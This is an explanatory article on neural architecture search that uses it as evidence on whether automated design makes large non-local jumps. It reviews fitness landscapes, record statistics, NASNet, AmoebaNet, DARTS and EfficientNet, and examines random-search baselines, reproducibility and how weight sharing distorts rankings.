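# Neural architecture search as evidence on whether machines make large design jumps

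## What a non-local design jump is and how a design search works

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. A computer program proposes a network's structure, measures how well the network performs, and uses the result to choose what to try next. Researchers have worked on the idea since at least the late 1980s, though it became a large field only after 2016 (White, Safari and colleagues, *Neural Architecture Search*, 2023). They have since applied the same approach to learning algorithms (the rules by which a network learns) and to mathematical algorithms, such as methods for multiplying matrices.

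These searches bear on an older question, whether a machine can make large design jumps. Biological evolution, on the usual account, changes organisms by small steps. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, start from that account, which they credit to the biologist François Jacob, and work out mathematically how a process of small steps gets stuck at a design that no small change improves. A human designer seems free of this limit. The essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The example probably overstates the difference a little, because the programmer works with components and habits that other people refined over decades. Automated design is a good place to look for an answer because researchers can often inspect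 what people gave the program, which designs it tried and how each one scored. The answer matters to the debate over an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would design ever better AI systems.

### The three parts of a search

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers inside those operations, and training adjusts them little by little until the outputs match known examples. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and which results feed into which later operations. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training begins, such as the size of each adjustment. Architecture and hyperparameters overlap, since any architecture can be written as a list of choices. White and colleagues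 observe that, in practice, most hyperparameters are independent of one another, while an architecture is a graph whose parts depend on one another.

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in an earlier survey also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, divided every such search into three parts, which also apply to searches for other kinds of design. The search space is the set of designs the search can express. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next design to try, such as choosing at random, imitating evolution, or using a language model's proposals. The performance estimate is a quick measurement used to rank candidates during the search.

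For example, suppose a simple space contains all networks of five layers in which each layer performs one of three operations, which makes 3⁵ = 243 designs. The strategy might start from a random design, change one layer at a time and keep every change that helps. The estimate might be a design's accuracy after ten minutes of training. Real spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰, so a search through a large one tests only a tiny fraction of it.

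In symbols, the search looks for the architecture *a* that minimises

L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = argmin_w L_train(w, a).

Here L_train is the error on the training examples, w\*(a) stands for the weights that minimize this error, and L_val is the error on separate examples not used to set the weights. Scoring one architecture therefore requires a complete training run, which takes so much computation that searches rely on shortcuts. Li and Talwalkar (2019) point out in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that stopping the training early saves most of this computation but makes the scores noisier. A search that relies on noisy scores can favor a design that scored well by chance.

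### Landscapes, local optima and jumps

Kauffman and Levin describe search using the fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology. Each design is a point, designs that differ by one edit are neighbours, and the height of a point is the design's performance. In the toy space every design has ten neighbours, because each of the five layers has two alternatives. A local optimum is a design that no single edit improves. A strategy that accepts only improving edits stops there, even if a far better design exists elsewhere.

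How soon this happens depends on how rugged the landscape is. In the extreme case, where neighbours' heights are unrelated, a design with D neighbours is a local optimum with probability 1/(D + 1). About 22 of the 243 toy designs would then be local optima. Kauffman and Levin put the average climb on such a landscape at no more than about log₂ D steps, which is about eleven for a chain of 100 amino acids with 1,900 neighbours. Most landscapes of practical interest are smoother, because a small change to a working design usually leaves it working about as well, so climbs on them go further.

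A non-local design jump is a move to a better design that differs in many parts at once and could not be reached by a series of small improvements. For example, a workshop that converts a machine from inch to metric threads has to change all the nuts and bolts together, because a metric bolt does not fit an inch nut, and every half-converted machine is worse than the original. A machine can differ just as much from its predecessor without a jump, if engineers changed twenty parts one at a time and each change helped on its own. A large difference between an old design and a new one is therefore not enough to show that a jump occurred.

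### Distance depends on the encoding

The number of edits between two designs can depend heavily on the encoding, the notation used to write them down. Replacing one operation in every block of a network with twenty identical blocks takes twenty edits if the notation lists each block separately, but only one if it describes a single block and says to repeat it twenty times. Architecture searches very often use the second kind of notation, looking for a small cell of operations and stacking copies of it. If the blocks work well only when they match, the original network may be a local optimum in the first notation but have a better neighbour in the second.

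In biology, too, a single edit to a gene can be a long jump for the protein it encodes. Kauffman and Levin mention that deleting one letter of DNA shifts the reading of everything after it, which changes almost every later amino acid in the protein. They also stress that the available moves determine which designs are neighbours.

*A Study on Encodings for Neural Architecture Search* (White, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) compared two families of encoding for neural networks. One records which operations connect to which, while the other lists the complete paths from input to output. Removing a connection that four paths share is one edit in the first encoding and four in the second. The study ran the same search strategies with different encodings on a stored collection of about 423,000 small image networks. The choice of encoding considerably affected the results, but no encoding was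 best for every purpose. In an evolutionary search, cutting the list of possible paths from 364 to 40 improved the outcome, because random edits to the full list tended to add uncommon paths that did not improve accuracy.

Whether a design counts as a non-local jump depends on the notation used to describe it. If people choose a notation in which one edit sensibly rewrites a whole network, much of the jump is theirs, and the program that makes the edit is taking a small step. The most defensible unit for comparing designs seems to be the component an engineer would recognise, rather than the line of code. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count differing modules because two programs can implement the same algorithm with different code, or share most of their code but differ at the core.

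### Why blind long jumps run out

A search can try to escape a local optimum by changing many parts of a design at random. Kauffman and Levin compare the search to moving through the Alps, where a one-metre step hardly changes the altitude but a fifty-kilometre move ends at an altitude unrelated to the starting point. A long enough random jump is therefore about as good as a fresh draw from the whole space, even if small changes have only small effects.

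The mathematics of records then applies. Among n independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the n-th draw beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/n. The expected number of new bests in G draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G, or about ln G + 0.58 (Godrèche and Luck, 2008, *A record-driven growth process*). A thousand draws give about 7.5 new bests, counting the first draw as one, and a million give about 14.4. These numbers don't depend on the shape of the quality distribution, provided there are no ties.

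The waits between improvements also tend to grow. If the latest improvement came at draw j, the chance of finding no other by draw m is j/m, which is one half when m = 2j. The median total number of draws therefore doubles from each improvement to the next. After an improvement at draw 100, the next one has a one in two chance of coming after draw 200 and a one in ten chance of coming after draw 1,000. The mean wait is infinite, a result that *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of the theory, highlights.

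Kauffman and Levin derived the doubling with an approximation. They treated each improvement as landing at its average position, halfway between the current rank and the top, which halves the share of designs that are still better. This gives log₂ G improvements in G trials, or about ten in a thousand, somewhat more than the exact theory gives because the approximation ignores the spread around the average. They tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, by rearranging whole tours of 100 cities at random. Each doubling of the number of trials added about 0.8 improvements, compared with 1 under the approximation and 0.69 under the exact formula.

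The number of improvements doesn't determine how large they are. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical best of a thousand draws is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the typical best of a million is about 4.8, by a formula derived in *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019). Blind search does much better when a few rare designs are far better than the rest, because the typical best then grows as a power of the number of draws. Whether a given design problem is like that is an empirical question.

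Non-local jumps work less well in larger designs. Kauffman and Levin also simulated networks of genes, rewiring half the connections at random in every generation, scoring the networks by how well they matched a target pattern, and keeping the best one. An average network matches half the pattern. After 100 generations, the best networks of 20 genes matched 88 per cent of the pattern, those of 50 genes 77 per cent, and those of 100 genes 67 per cent. The scores of random variants cluster more closely around the average when the design is more complex, so an outstanding variant is less likely.

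Steps somewhat larger than a single edit can still work better. In the salesman simulations, swapping one pair of cities at a time stopped producing better tours after about sixty steps, while making two or three swaps at once kept finding them. Four swaps did worse than three, and a complete reshuffle did worse still, presumably because it abandons the good region already found. Long jumps also work well early in a search. Half of all random draws beat an average starting point, but only one in a thousand beats a design already better than 99.9 per cent of the alternatives, and mature engineering mostly starts from designs that good.

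Making long jumps at random is a poor strategy, so a useful jump needs knowledge of which distant designs are likely to be good. That knowledge might be a theory of why the present design works, experience with related designs, or a model that predicts the scores of untried designs. It might also be implicit in the notation used to describe designs. Much of the disagreement about automated design is about whether the search acquired this knowledge or the people who set it up supplied it beforehand.

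### Tuning, recombination and space expansion

New designs also differ in what is new about them. Tuning changes numbers or details but keeps every main component, as when a search widens a network's layers. Recombination puts components that people had already invented into a new combination. Space expansion introduces a component or structure absent from earlier designs. Yang and colleagues distinguish nearly the same three routes to better designs. They judge tuning the easiest, though the starting design limits it. They judge space expansion the hardest but with the greatest potential, and recombination a compromise between the two.

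Expanding the design space is different from making a non-local jump. Swapping ten interdependent components at once may be a non-local jump, even if every component is old. Adding one new component to an existing network expands the space but may be only a small step. Whether a design counts as "absent from earlier designs" also depends on which earlier designs one has collected, and an incomplete collection makes a machine look more inventive than it is.

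### Five questions for every case

How much a case of automated design says about large jumps depends on five things.

1. What did people supply? The list includes the components, the notation, the starting design and the score, along with any choices people made after looking at the results. A narrow space full of good designs makes success easy and surprise unlikely.

2. How far does the result lie from the nearest earlier design? The comparison has to be with the closest relative, in recognisable components. A comparison with the best-known design of the day can overstate the distance.

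3. Could small steps have reached it? A log in which one improving edit follows another settles the matter against a jump. The reverse is harder to establish, since a search that leapt across a valley may have missed a path around it.

4. Did the method beat a matched baseline? The usual baseline is random search in the same space with the same resources. Li and Talwalkar found that some published comparisons had allowed random search only a few evaluations, which says little about the strategy under test.

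5. Did the result last in use? A design can win on the estimate that guided its search and fail at a larger scale or on other data. Adoption is an imperfect test, because engineers also pass over good designs that are awkward to run, but years of use by people with no stake in the original search are hard to put down to a lucky score.

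## The first large searches for image networks, 2016–2019

The rapid growth of architecture search after 2016 began with an experiment at Google Brain, a Google AI research group. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a neural network to design other neural networks. By 2019 such searches had set records in image recognition and produced networks for use on phones. Those records were broken long ago, but the papers describe their search spaces in enough detail to separate the machine's contribution from that of the people who set up the search.

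### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le's image networks consist mostly of convolutions, operations that slide a small filter across an image and record how strongly each patch matches it. A string describes each architecture by listing the choices made for every layer: the filter's height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it. A link that bypasses the layers in between is called a skip connection.

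The controller, which writes these strings, is a small recurrent network: it produces a sequence one item at a time and bases each item on the ones before. It assigns a probability to each option for the first choice, draws one, and continues until the string is complete. A program then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through the training images. Its accuracy on 5,000 separate images becomes the controller's reward R (Zoph and Le cubed the accuracy, which widens the gap between good and very good networks). The controller's weights then move in the direction

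(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · (Rₖ − b).

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in a string, and b is a running average of earlier results. All of a network's choices become more likely if it beats the average and less likely if it falls short. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The formula gives every choice in a network the same credit, whether or not it helped, so the search needs thousands of networks to average out the luck.

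Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They used 800 GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives the duration as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images. The closest hand-built rival, a version of DenseNet (a network in which layers feed many later layers directly), had an error of 3.74 per cent, and a more economical DenseNet had the lowest error of the three, 3.46 per cent. People also designed part of the 3.65 per cent network. Zoph and Le fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarizing small patches, and grouped the other layers into blocks of three. After the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error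 from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent. Before that change the network had 7.1 million weights and was less accurate than a hand-built DenseNet of about the same size, which had 7.0 million weights and an error of 4.10 per cent.

Zoph and Le describe another of their networks, with 15 layers and an error of 5.50 per cent, as a local optimum. Adding every possible skip connection raised its error slightly, to 5.56 per cent, and removing all skip connections raised it to 7.97 per cent. Both tests change many connections at once, so they are weak evidence on whether any single edit would have helped. The second test does show how much the network depended on skip connections, which people had invented.

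A second search looked for a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. The controller tried 15,000 cells from a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶. Networks were compared by their perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. A network with the new cell reached 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier network, but it had 54 million weights. A version with 25 million, close to the earlier network's 24 million, scored 64.0.

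That lead did not last, because better tuning let the usual hand-built cell, the LSTM (long short-term memory) from 1997, overtake the machine-designed one. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) lists an LSTM with 24 million weights that reached 59.5 after other researchers had searched extensively for good training settings. The machine-designed cell also resembled the LSTM in its first few steps, and Zoph and Le had built the LSTM's memory variable into the search space. The new cell did carry over to other work. When Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system without retuning anything, the system's score rose by 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

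### Repeated cells and ageing evolution

Searching over whole networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, would have taken far too much computation. Zoph and colleagues instead searched for a cell on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, and stacked copies of it into a bigger network for ImageNet. They called the result NASNet.

The controller designs two cells, a normal one that preserves the size of the image and a reduction cell that halves its height and width. Each cell contains five blocks. For every block, the controller picks two earlier results, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine them, so the two cells take 50 choices. People set everything outside the cells by hand, including the order of the two types, the number of repeats and the number of filters. Zoph and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks, each for 20 passes through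 the training data, over four days on 500 GPUs. They then trained the top 250 fully and kept the best one.

On ImageNet, the largest NASNet classified 82.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best published hand-built network. SENet, a hand-built network not yet published, also reached 82.7 per cent but needed nearly twice as much arithmetic. A small NASNet reached 74.0 per cent, about three points better than networks built by hand for phones, with a similar amount of arithmetic. These were real gains at the time, and they came on a dataset that the search had not used.

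Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a much simpler strategy. Their search starts with a population of 100 random designs. In each cycle it draws 25 designs at random, copies the most accurate, and makes one random edit to the copy, either swapping one operation for another or rerouting one input. It then trains the edited copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest design, whereas earlier methods usually removed the worst.

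Real and colleagues conjecture that ageing limits the damage from noisy scores. If designs are removed only for bad scores, one that was lucky once can stay for the whole search and leave many descendants. With ageing, a design survives only through copies that score well again when retrained. To support the conjecture, they simulated a toy problem whose only difficulty was noise, and ageing did better as the problem grew larger.

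They then compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the NASNet space. Each strategy trained 20,000 networks in each of five runs, with the same code for building and training them. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning was about as accurate by the end, though the evolved networks needed less arithmetic. Random search was the least accurate. According to Elsken and colleagues, after people had enlarged the best networks from each search, random search had an error of about 4 per cent and the other two about 3.5. The gap had been about two points among the small networks used during the search, so most of it disappeared at full size.

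Evolution matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning by making one edit at a time, although the reinforcement learning controller wrote a complete pair of cells each time and could in principle change all 50 choices at once. Edited copies entered the population even when they were worse than their parents, so a line of descent could pass through slightly worse designs on the way to better ones. A much worse design would nearly always have ended the line, because only the best of 25 designs was copied. Good cells in this space could therefore be reached by small steps, at least when a step is counted as one edit to a cell, though one edit to the normal cell changes all 18 copies.

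The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, only marginally better than NASNet at the same size. A version enlarged by hand to 469 million weights set a record of 83.9 per cent. Real and colleagues designed a later variant, AmoebaNet-D, partly by hand. They looked at which edits were still helping late in a search, made more edits of the same kind themselves, and won a competition for the cheapest training on ImageNet.

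### Cheaper search through weight sharing

The early searches threw away the weights of every network they tested. Pham and colleagues developed a method called ENAS that shares weights between candidates instead. They defined one large graph that contains every candidate as a part, and gave each operation in it a single set of weights, which all candidates use. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights on candidates that the controller proposes and training the controller, using the current shared weights to score each candidate. Finally, it retrains one chosen design from scratch. The search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU.

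The drawback is a less reliable performance estimate. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance, because the same weights must also work for all the others. Architectures may therefore rank differently under shared weights than after separate training.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dropped the controller altogether. Their cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes, and each node can receive input from all earlier ones. DARTS does not pick one operation for each connection. It runs all of them and mixes the results:

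ō(x) = Σ_o p_o · o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′).

Here x is the input, o is one of eight options (including "zero", which means no connection), and each option has an adjustable number α_o. The second expression, a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. With three options and α values of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Because the shares vary smoothly, ordinary training methods can adjust them. DARTS alternates between changing α to reduce the error on validation images and changing the weights to reduce the error on training images. Solving the problem exactly would require a complete training run for each change to α, which DARTS replaces with a single training step.

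At the end, the program turns the mixture into an ordinary network. On each connection it picks the operation with the largest share, ignoring "zero". For each node it then keeps the two connections whose chosen operations have the largest shares and deletes the others. It discards the weights and trains the remaining design from scratch. A good mixture may not make a good network once most of its parts are gone, and Liu, Simonyan and Yang list this discrepancy as a weakness.

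The following figures come from their comparison on CIFAR-10. The networks have between 2.8 and 4.6 million weights, and all used cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each image.

| Search | GPU-days | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| ENAS (weight sharing) | 0.5 | 2.89 |
| DARTS (softmax mixture) | 4 | 2.76 |
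| Random search in the DARTS space | 4 | 3.29 |

The computation required fell by a factor of several hundred or more, with little loss of accuracy. The last row shows that the best of 24 random designs from the DARTS space, which holds about 10¹⁸, came within about half a point of the DARTS result, so good designs must be common in that space. On Penn Treebank, the best of eight random cells reached a perplexity of 59.4, better than the 62.4 that Zoph and Le had obtained from a search through 15,000. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and that improvement apparently mattered more than the choice of cell.

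### MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet

The searched networks that engineers adopted most widely came from more conservative search spaces. MnasNet, an earlier Google search for phone networks, started from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network made of one type of efficient block. It varied the filter size, width and number of blocks at each stage, among other things. The search rewarded both accuracy and speed on a phone.

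In *Searching for MobileNetV3*, Howard and colleagues (2019) reused a MnasNet network as the starting point for their larger model and ran a new search for the smaller one. They then trimmed the layers with NetAdapt, an algorithm designed to work in small steps. At each step it generates slightly faster variants, trains them briefly and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and speed.

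People made the remaining changes, some of which lay outside the search space. They rearranged the slow last layers, which saved 7 milliseconds on a phone, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved 2 more. They also replaced the swish function with an approximation that is faster to compute. The large model matched MnasNet's accuracy of 75.2 per cent on ImageNet but took 51 milliseconds per image instead of 71. The two layer changes account for nearly half of that saving.

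*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) has two separate parts, a searched network and a rule for enlarging it. Tan and Le searched the MnasNet space for a network that combined high accuracy with about 400 million arithmetic operations per image. The result, EfficientNet-B0, closely resembles MnasNet. It repeats MobileNetV2's block 16 times, with filters three or five pixels wide, between an ordinary first layer and a standard final stage.

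The enlarging rule is human work. Engineers had usually made networks bigger by adding layers, adding filters or using larger images, one at a time. Tan and Le argued that the three should grow together and wrote

depth = α^φ, width = β^φ, image size = γ^φ, with α · β² · γ² ≈ 2.

The number φ sets how much larger the network becomes. The formula squares the factors for width and image size because doubling either one quadruples the arithmetic, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Each increase of φ by one roughly doubles the arithmetic. A small grid search, which tries a list of values, gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. That step was automated, but it tuned three numbers in a formula that people wrote.

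EfficientNet-B0 classifies 77.1 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. The largest version, B7, reaches 84.3 per cent entirely through enlargement, with no further search for structure. Enlarging B0 in only one dimension raised its accuracy to about 79 per cent, while the rule for enlarging all dimensions together raised it to 81.1 per cent with similar computation. The rule also improved MobileNets and ResNet, which people had designed. The search produced a good small network, but much of what made EfficientNet famous came from a human idea about how to proportion the enlargement. B7's closest competitor was an enlarged AmoebaNet with 8.4 times as many weights, so on this benchmark the human rule improved on an earlier searched design.

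### How far the designs lay from earlier ones

People supplied nearly every recognisable component of these networks. Zoph and colleagues chose NASNet's 13 operations for their "prevalence in the CNN [convolutional neural network] literature". The operations were the identity, which passes its input on unchanged, and various forms of convolution and pooling. The table lists the main things the searches inherited.

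| Inherited part | Earlier hand-built design | Searches that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Separable convolution, which filters each channel of the image on its own and then mixes the channels | Xception, MobileNet | All after Zoph and Le |
| Skip connection that adds an earlier result | ResNet | All after Zoph and Le |
| Skip connection that places results side by side | DenseNet | Zoph and Le, ENAS |
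| Module with several parallel branches | Inception | NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS |
| Stack of repeated modules | VGG, Inception, ResNet | NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS |
| More filters as the image shrinks | AlexNet, VGG | NASNet, AmoebaNet |
| Block that widens, filters and narrows again | MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV3, EfficientNet |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens or weakens whole channels | SENet | MobileNetV3, EfficientNet |

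None of the searches could produce an operation that was not already on its list. NASNet and AmoebaNet recombine existing components. Their wiring is irregular and probably unlike anything an engineer would have drawn, but they are clearly most similar to Inception and ResNet. The searched parts of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are closer to tuning. Later studies examined how much of the accuracy came from the cell space itself.

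The evidence that these methods beat random search is mixed. Zoph and colleagues found reinforcement learning more than one point ahead of random search after short training runs, but concluded that random search was hard to beat in their search space. Liu, Simonyan and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search*, lost only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 when they switched from evolution to random search, which cut the search from 36 hours to one. The ENAS paper reports a much larger gap, with 3.54 per cent error for ENAS and 6.77 for the random baseline, but that baseline was a single random pair of cells, so it hardly tests random search. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes later tests, in some of which random search did at least as well as established methods.

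The more unusual designs also worked less well in practice. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a review of the field, reports that networks from search spaces like NASNet's have so many branches that they run slowly. The more conventional designs were used well beyond Google. *Phase Recognition in Contrast-Enhanced CT Scans based on Deep Learning* (2022) describes a medical system built mainly on EfficientNet, and astronomers used MobileNetV3 to look for distant quasars in *Streamlined Lensed Quasar Identification in Multiband Images via Ensemble Networks* (2023). EfficientNet still appears in *Google is all you need* (2025), a paper on lightweight classifiers. Such networks remain useful where computing power is scarce, but larger ones have taken the accuracy records in image recognition. Many of these larger networks are based on the transformer, an architecture that people designed in 2017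 for translation.

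## Random search as a rival to architecture search

Random search draws designs at random from a search space, scores each one and keeps the best. It learns nothing from one draw to the next, so a strategy that learns should beat it comfortably. In 2019 three groups of researchers compared it with the leading architecture searches and found that their advantage was much smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested, and in some cases absent. Other studies describe search spaces where guided search clearly wins. The result seems to depend mostly on how common good designs are and how reliably the search can score them.

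### Why random search can do well

Suppose a fraction p of the designs in a space are good enough. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one of 60 random draws lands in the top 5 per cent of designs is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This chance does not depend on the size of the space, so it is the same among 10¹⁸ designs as among a few thousand. A 95 per cent chance of reaching the top fraction p takes about 3/p draws, which is 300 for the top 1 per cent and 3,000 for the top 0.1 per cent.

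The formula concerns rank, and a high-ranking design may be only slightly more accurate than an average one. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, drew 214 random designs from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. The worst classified 96.18 per cent of the test images correctly and the best 97.56 per cent, with an average of 97.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 5 per cent begins at about 97.4. Sixty draws would usually include a design that good, and the best of all 214 was less than 0.2 points higher. A clever search strategy could therefore gain little, unless the space contains far better designs that the sample missed.

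Random search also benefits when only a few choices matter. The survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives this as the reason random search often matches more structured methods. Suppose a design involves 20 choices with three options each, but only three choices affect accuracy much. One random design in 27 gets all three right, and 60 draws include such a design about 90 per cent of the time. If all 20 choices had to fit together, only one design in 3.5 billion would work, and random search would almost certainly miss it. When random search succeeds in a space, it is therefore evidence that good designs there do not depend on many free choices matching one another.

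### Li and Talwalkar's two random searches

The ENAS and DARTS papers had tried at most 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS and added early stopping, a standard shortcut from hyperparameter tuning. Their program trains each random design for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 passes, so bad designs use very little computation. An image design took 19 minutes on average on one GPU, compared with four hours for full training, so the program could try more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. On Penn Treebank, it tried more than 300 in two GPU-days.

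The other version combines random search with weight sharing, and it too does not learn which designs to propose. The program trains one shared network, using a different random design for each small batch of data. It then scores thousands of new random designs with the shared weights and picks the best. After four such searches, it retrains the four selected designs separately and keeps one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
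|---|---|---|
| Random baseline in the DARTS paper | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 (best run 2.85) | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 (best run 2.71) | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as published | 2.89 | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 (best run 2.62) | 55.9 |

With early stopping, random search roughly matched ENAS but used far more compute. On CIFAR-10 it reached an error of 2.85 per cent, against 2.89 for ENAS, but that was the best of ten training runs of a single design, and the average was 3.03. ENAS had published only one figure, so comparing it with either the best run or the average is not quite fair. On Penn Treebank the comparison may favour ENAS, because Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce its published perplexity of 56.3, and the same cell reached only 58.6 when the DARTS researchers retrained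 it with their own code. DARTS remained ahead of random search with early stopping on both benchmarks.

The weight-sharing version reached a perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank, the best result of any architecture search at the time, although a hand-designed LSTM with an improved output layer had already reached 54.4. Repeating the search with different random numbers gave 56.5, worse than the early-stopping result. Six runs on CIFAR-10 had error rates from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted the weight-sharing settings step by step until the results were competitive, so the method still depended on some skilled tuning by people.

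### Reproducing a search

Li and Talwalkar distinguish exact reproducibility, where rerunning the code gives the published number, from broad reproducibility, where a fresh run gives a similar one. They checked 12 papers that introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Six released the search code, and seven released the code for training the final design. None supplied the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, so no result was exactly reproducible. Ten reported only the best design found, presumably from a single search.

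The result of a single search can be misleading. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the four designs from scratch. The design that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci trained 32 random designs twice each, changing only the seed, and accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Those changes are large compared with the spread of 0.23 points between designs. A researcher who runs a search several times and publishes only the best result in effect draws extra random samples without counting them.

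Repeating searches used to be very expensive. Li and Talwalkar's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Benchmarks that store the accuracy of every design in a small search space have since made repeated searches much cheaper, and reporting has improved. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) includes a completed checklist with questions about random search, repeated runs and seeds. *LESS* (2026) reports 24 independently seeded searches, eight of which form a separate replication of the first 16. Random search is still a standard comparison, and *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes it as the simplest baseline, yet a competitive one.

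### How weight sharing scrambles the ranking

In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) gave search methods an easier test than Li and Talwalkar did. They compared the result of each search with one random design instead of the best of many, and repeated the comparison ten times. On Penn Treebank, random designs had an average validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO, a method that learns to predict the quality of designs. On CIFAR-10, random designs averaged 96.4 per cent accuracy, and the three methods averaged between 96.6 and 96.9 per cent.

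In Yu and colleagues' statistical tests on the image results, ENAS and NAO were reliably ahead of random sampling, so the paper's conclusion that none of the methods significantly outperformed it is too strong there. However, the lead was less than half a point, and the methods had used computation to find their designs, while random sampling needed no search.

Small differences could mean that all designs in these spaces are about equally good, or that the methods failed to find the better ones. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues tested the methods on spaces where they knew the quality of every design. One contained only 32 recurrent cells. None of the three methods ever found the best cell, and DARTS found none of the top five in ten runs. By the best-of-N formula, ten random draws would have found a top-five cell about 82 per cent of the time.

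The other space was the stored collection of about 423,000 image networks. If the best design from ten searches has rank r among R designs, ten random draws all rank below it with probability (1 − r/R)¹⁰. NAO's best design ranked 19,552nd, so it had a 62 per cent chance of beating all ten random draws. The chance was 24 per cent for DARTS and 7 per cent for ENAS.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to weight sharing. They compared the shared-weight ranking with the true ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Tau averaged −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for the largest image networks. A tau of 0.195 means that the shared-weight ranking orders about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with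 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was better for smaller image networks, with a tau of 0.441 in the smallest space.

When ENAS and NAO learned from the true accuracies instead of the shared-weight scores, their chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7 to 90 per cent for ENAS and from 62 to 92 per cent for NAO. The search strategies could evidently learn, but the shared-weight scores had given them little useful information.

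Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that rankings from shared weights correlated somewhat with the true ranking, but differed greatly between runs and were too poor to pick good designs. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes ranking 10,000 designs before and after training the shared weights for another tenth of a pass through the data. Tau between the two rankings was only 0.547.

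These findings seem to conflict with Li and Talwalkar's success with weight sharing. The most likely explanation is that almost any design in the DARTS space performs well. If a search with shared weights yields a nearly random design, then running four searches and retraining the resulting designs separately amounts to choosing the best of four random designs, which is already quite good in that space.

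### Search gains and training tricks

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination they trained eight random designs and eight searched designs from the same space in the same way, and calculated the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched designs and Acc_r that of the random ones. Because both groups share a space and a training method, the measure isolates what the search strategy adds. A method that merely starts from a better space gets no credit for it.

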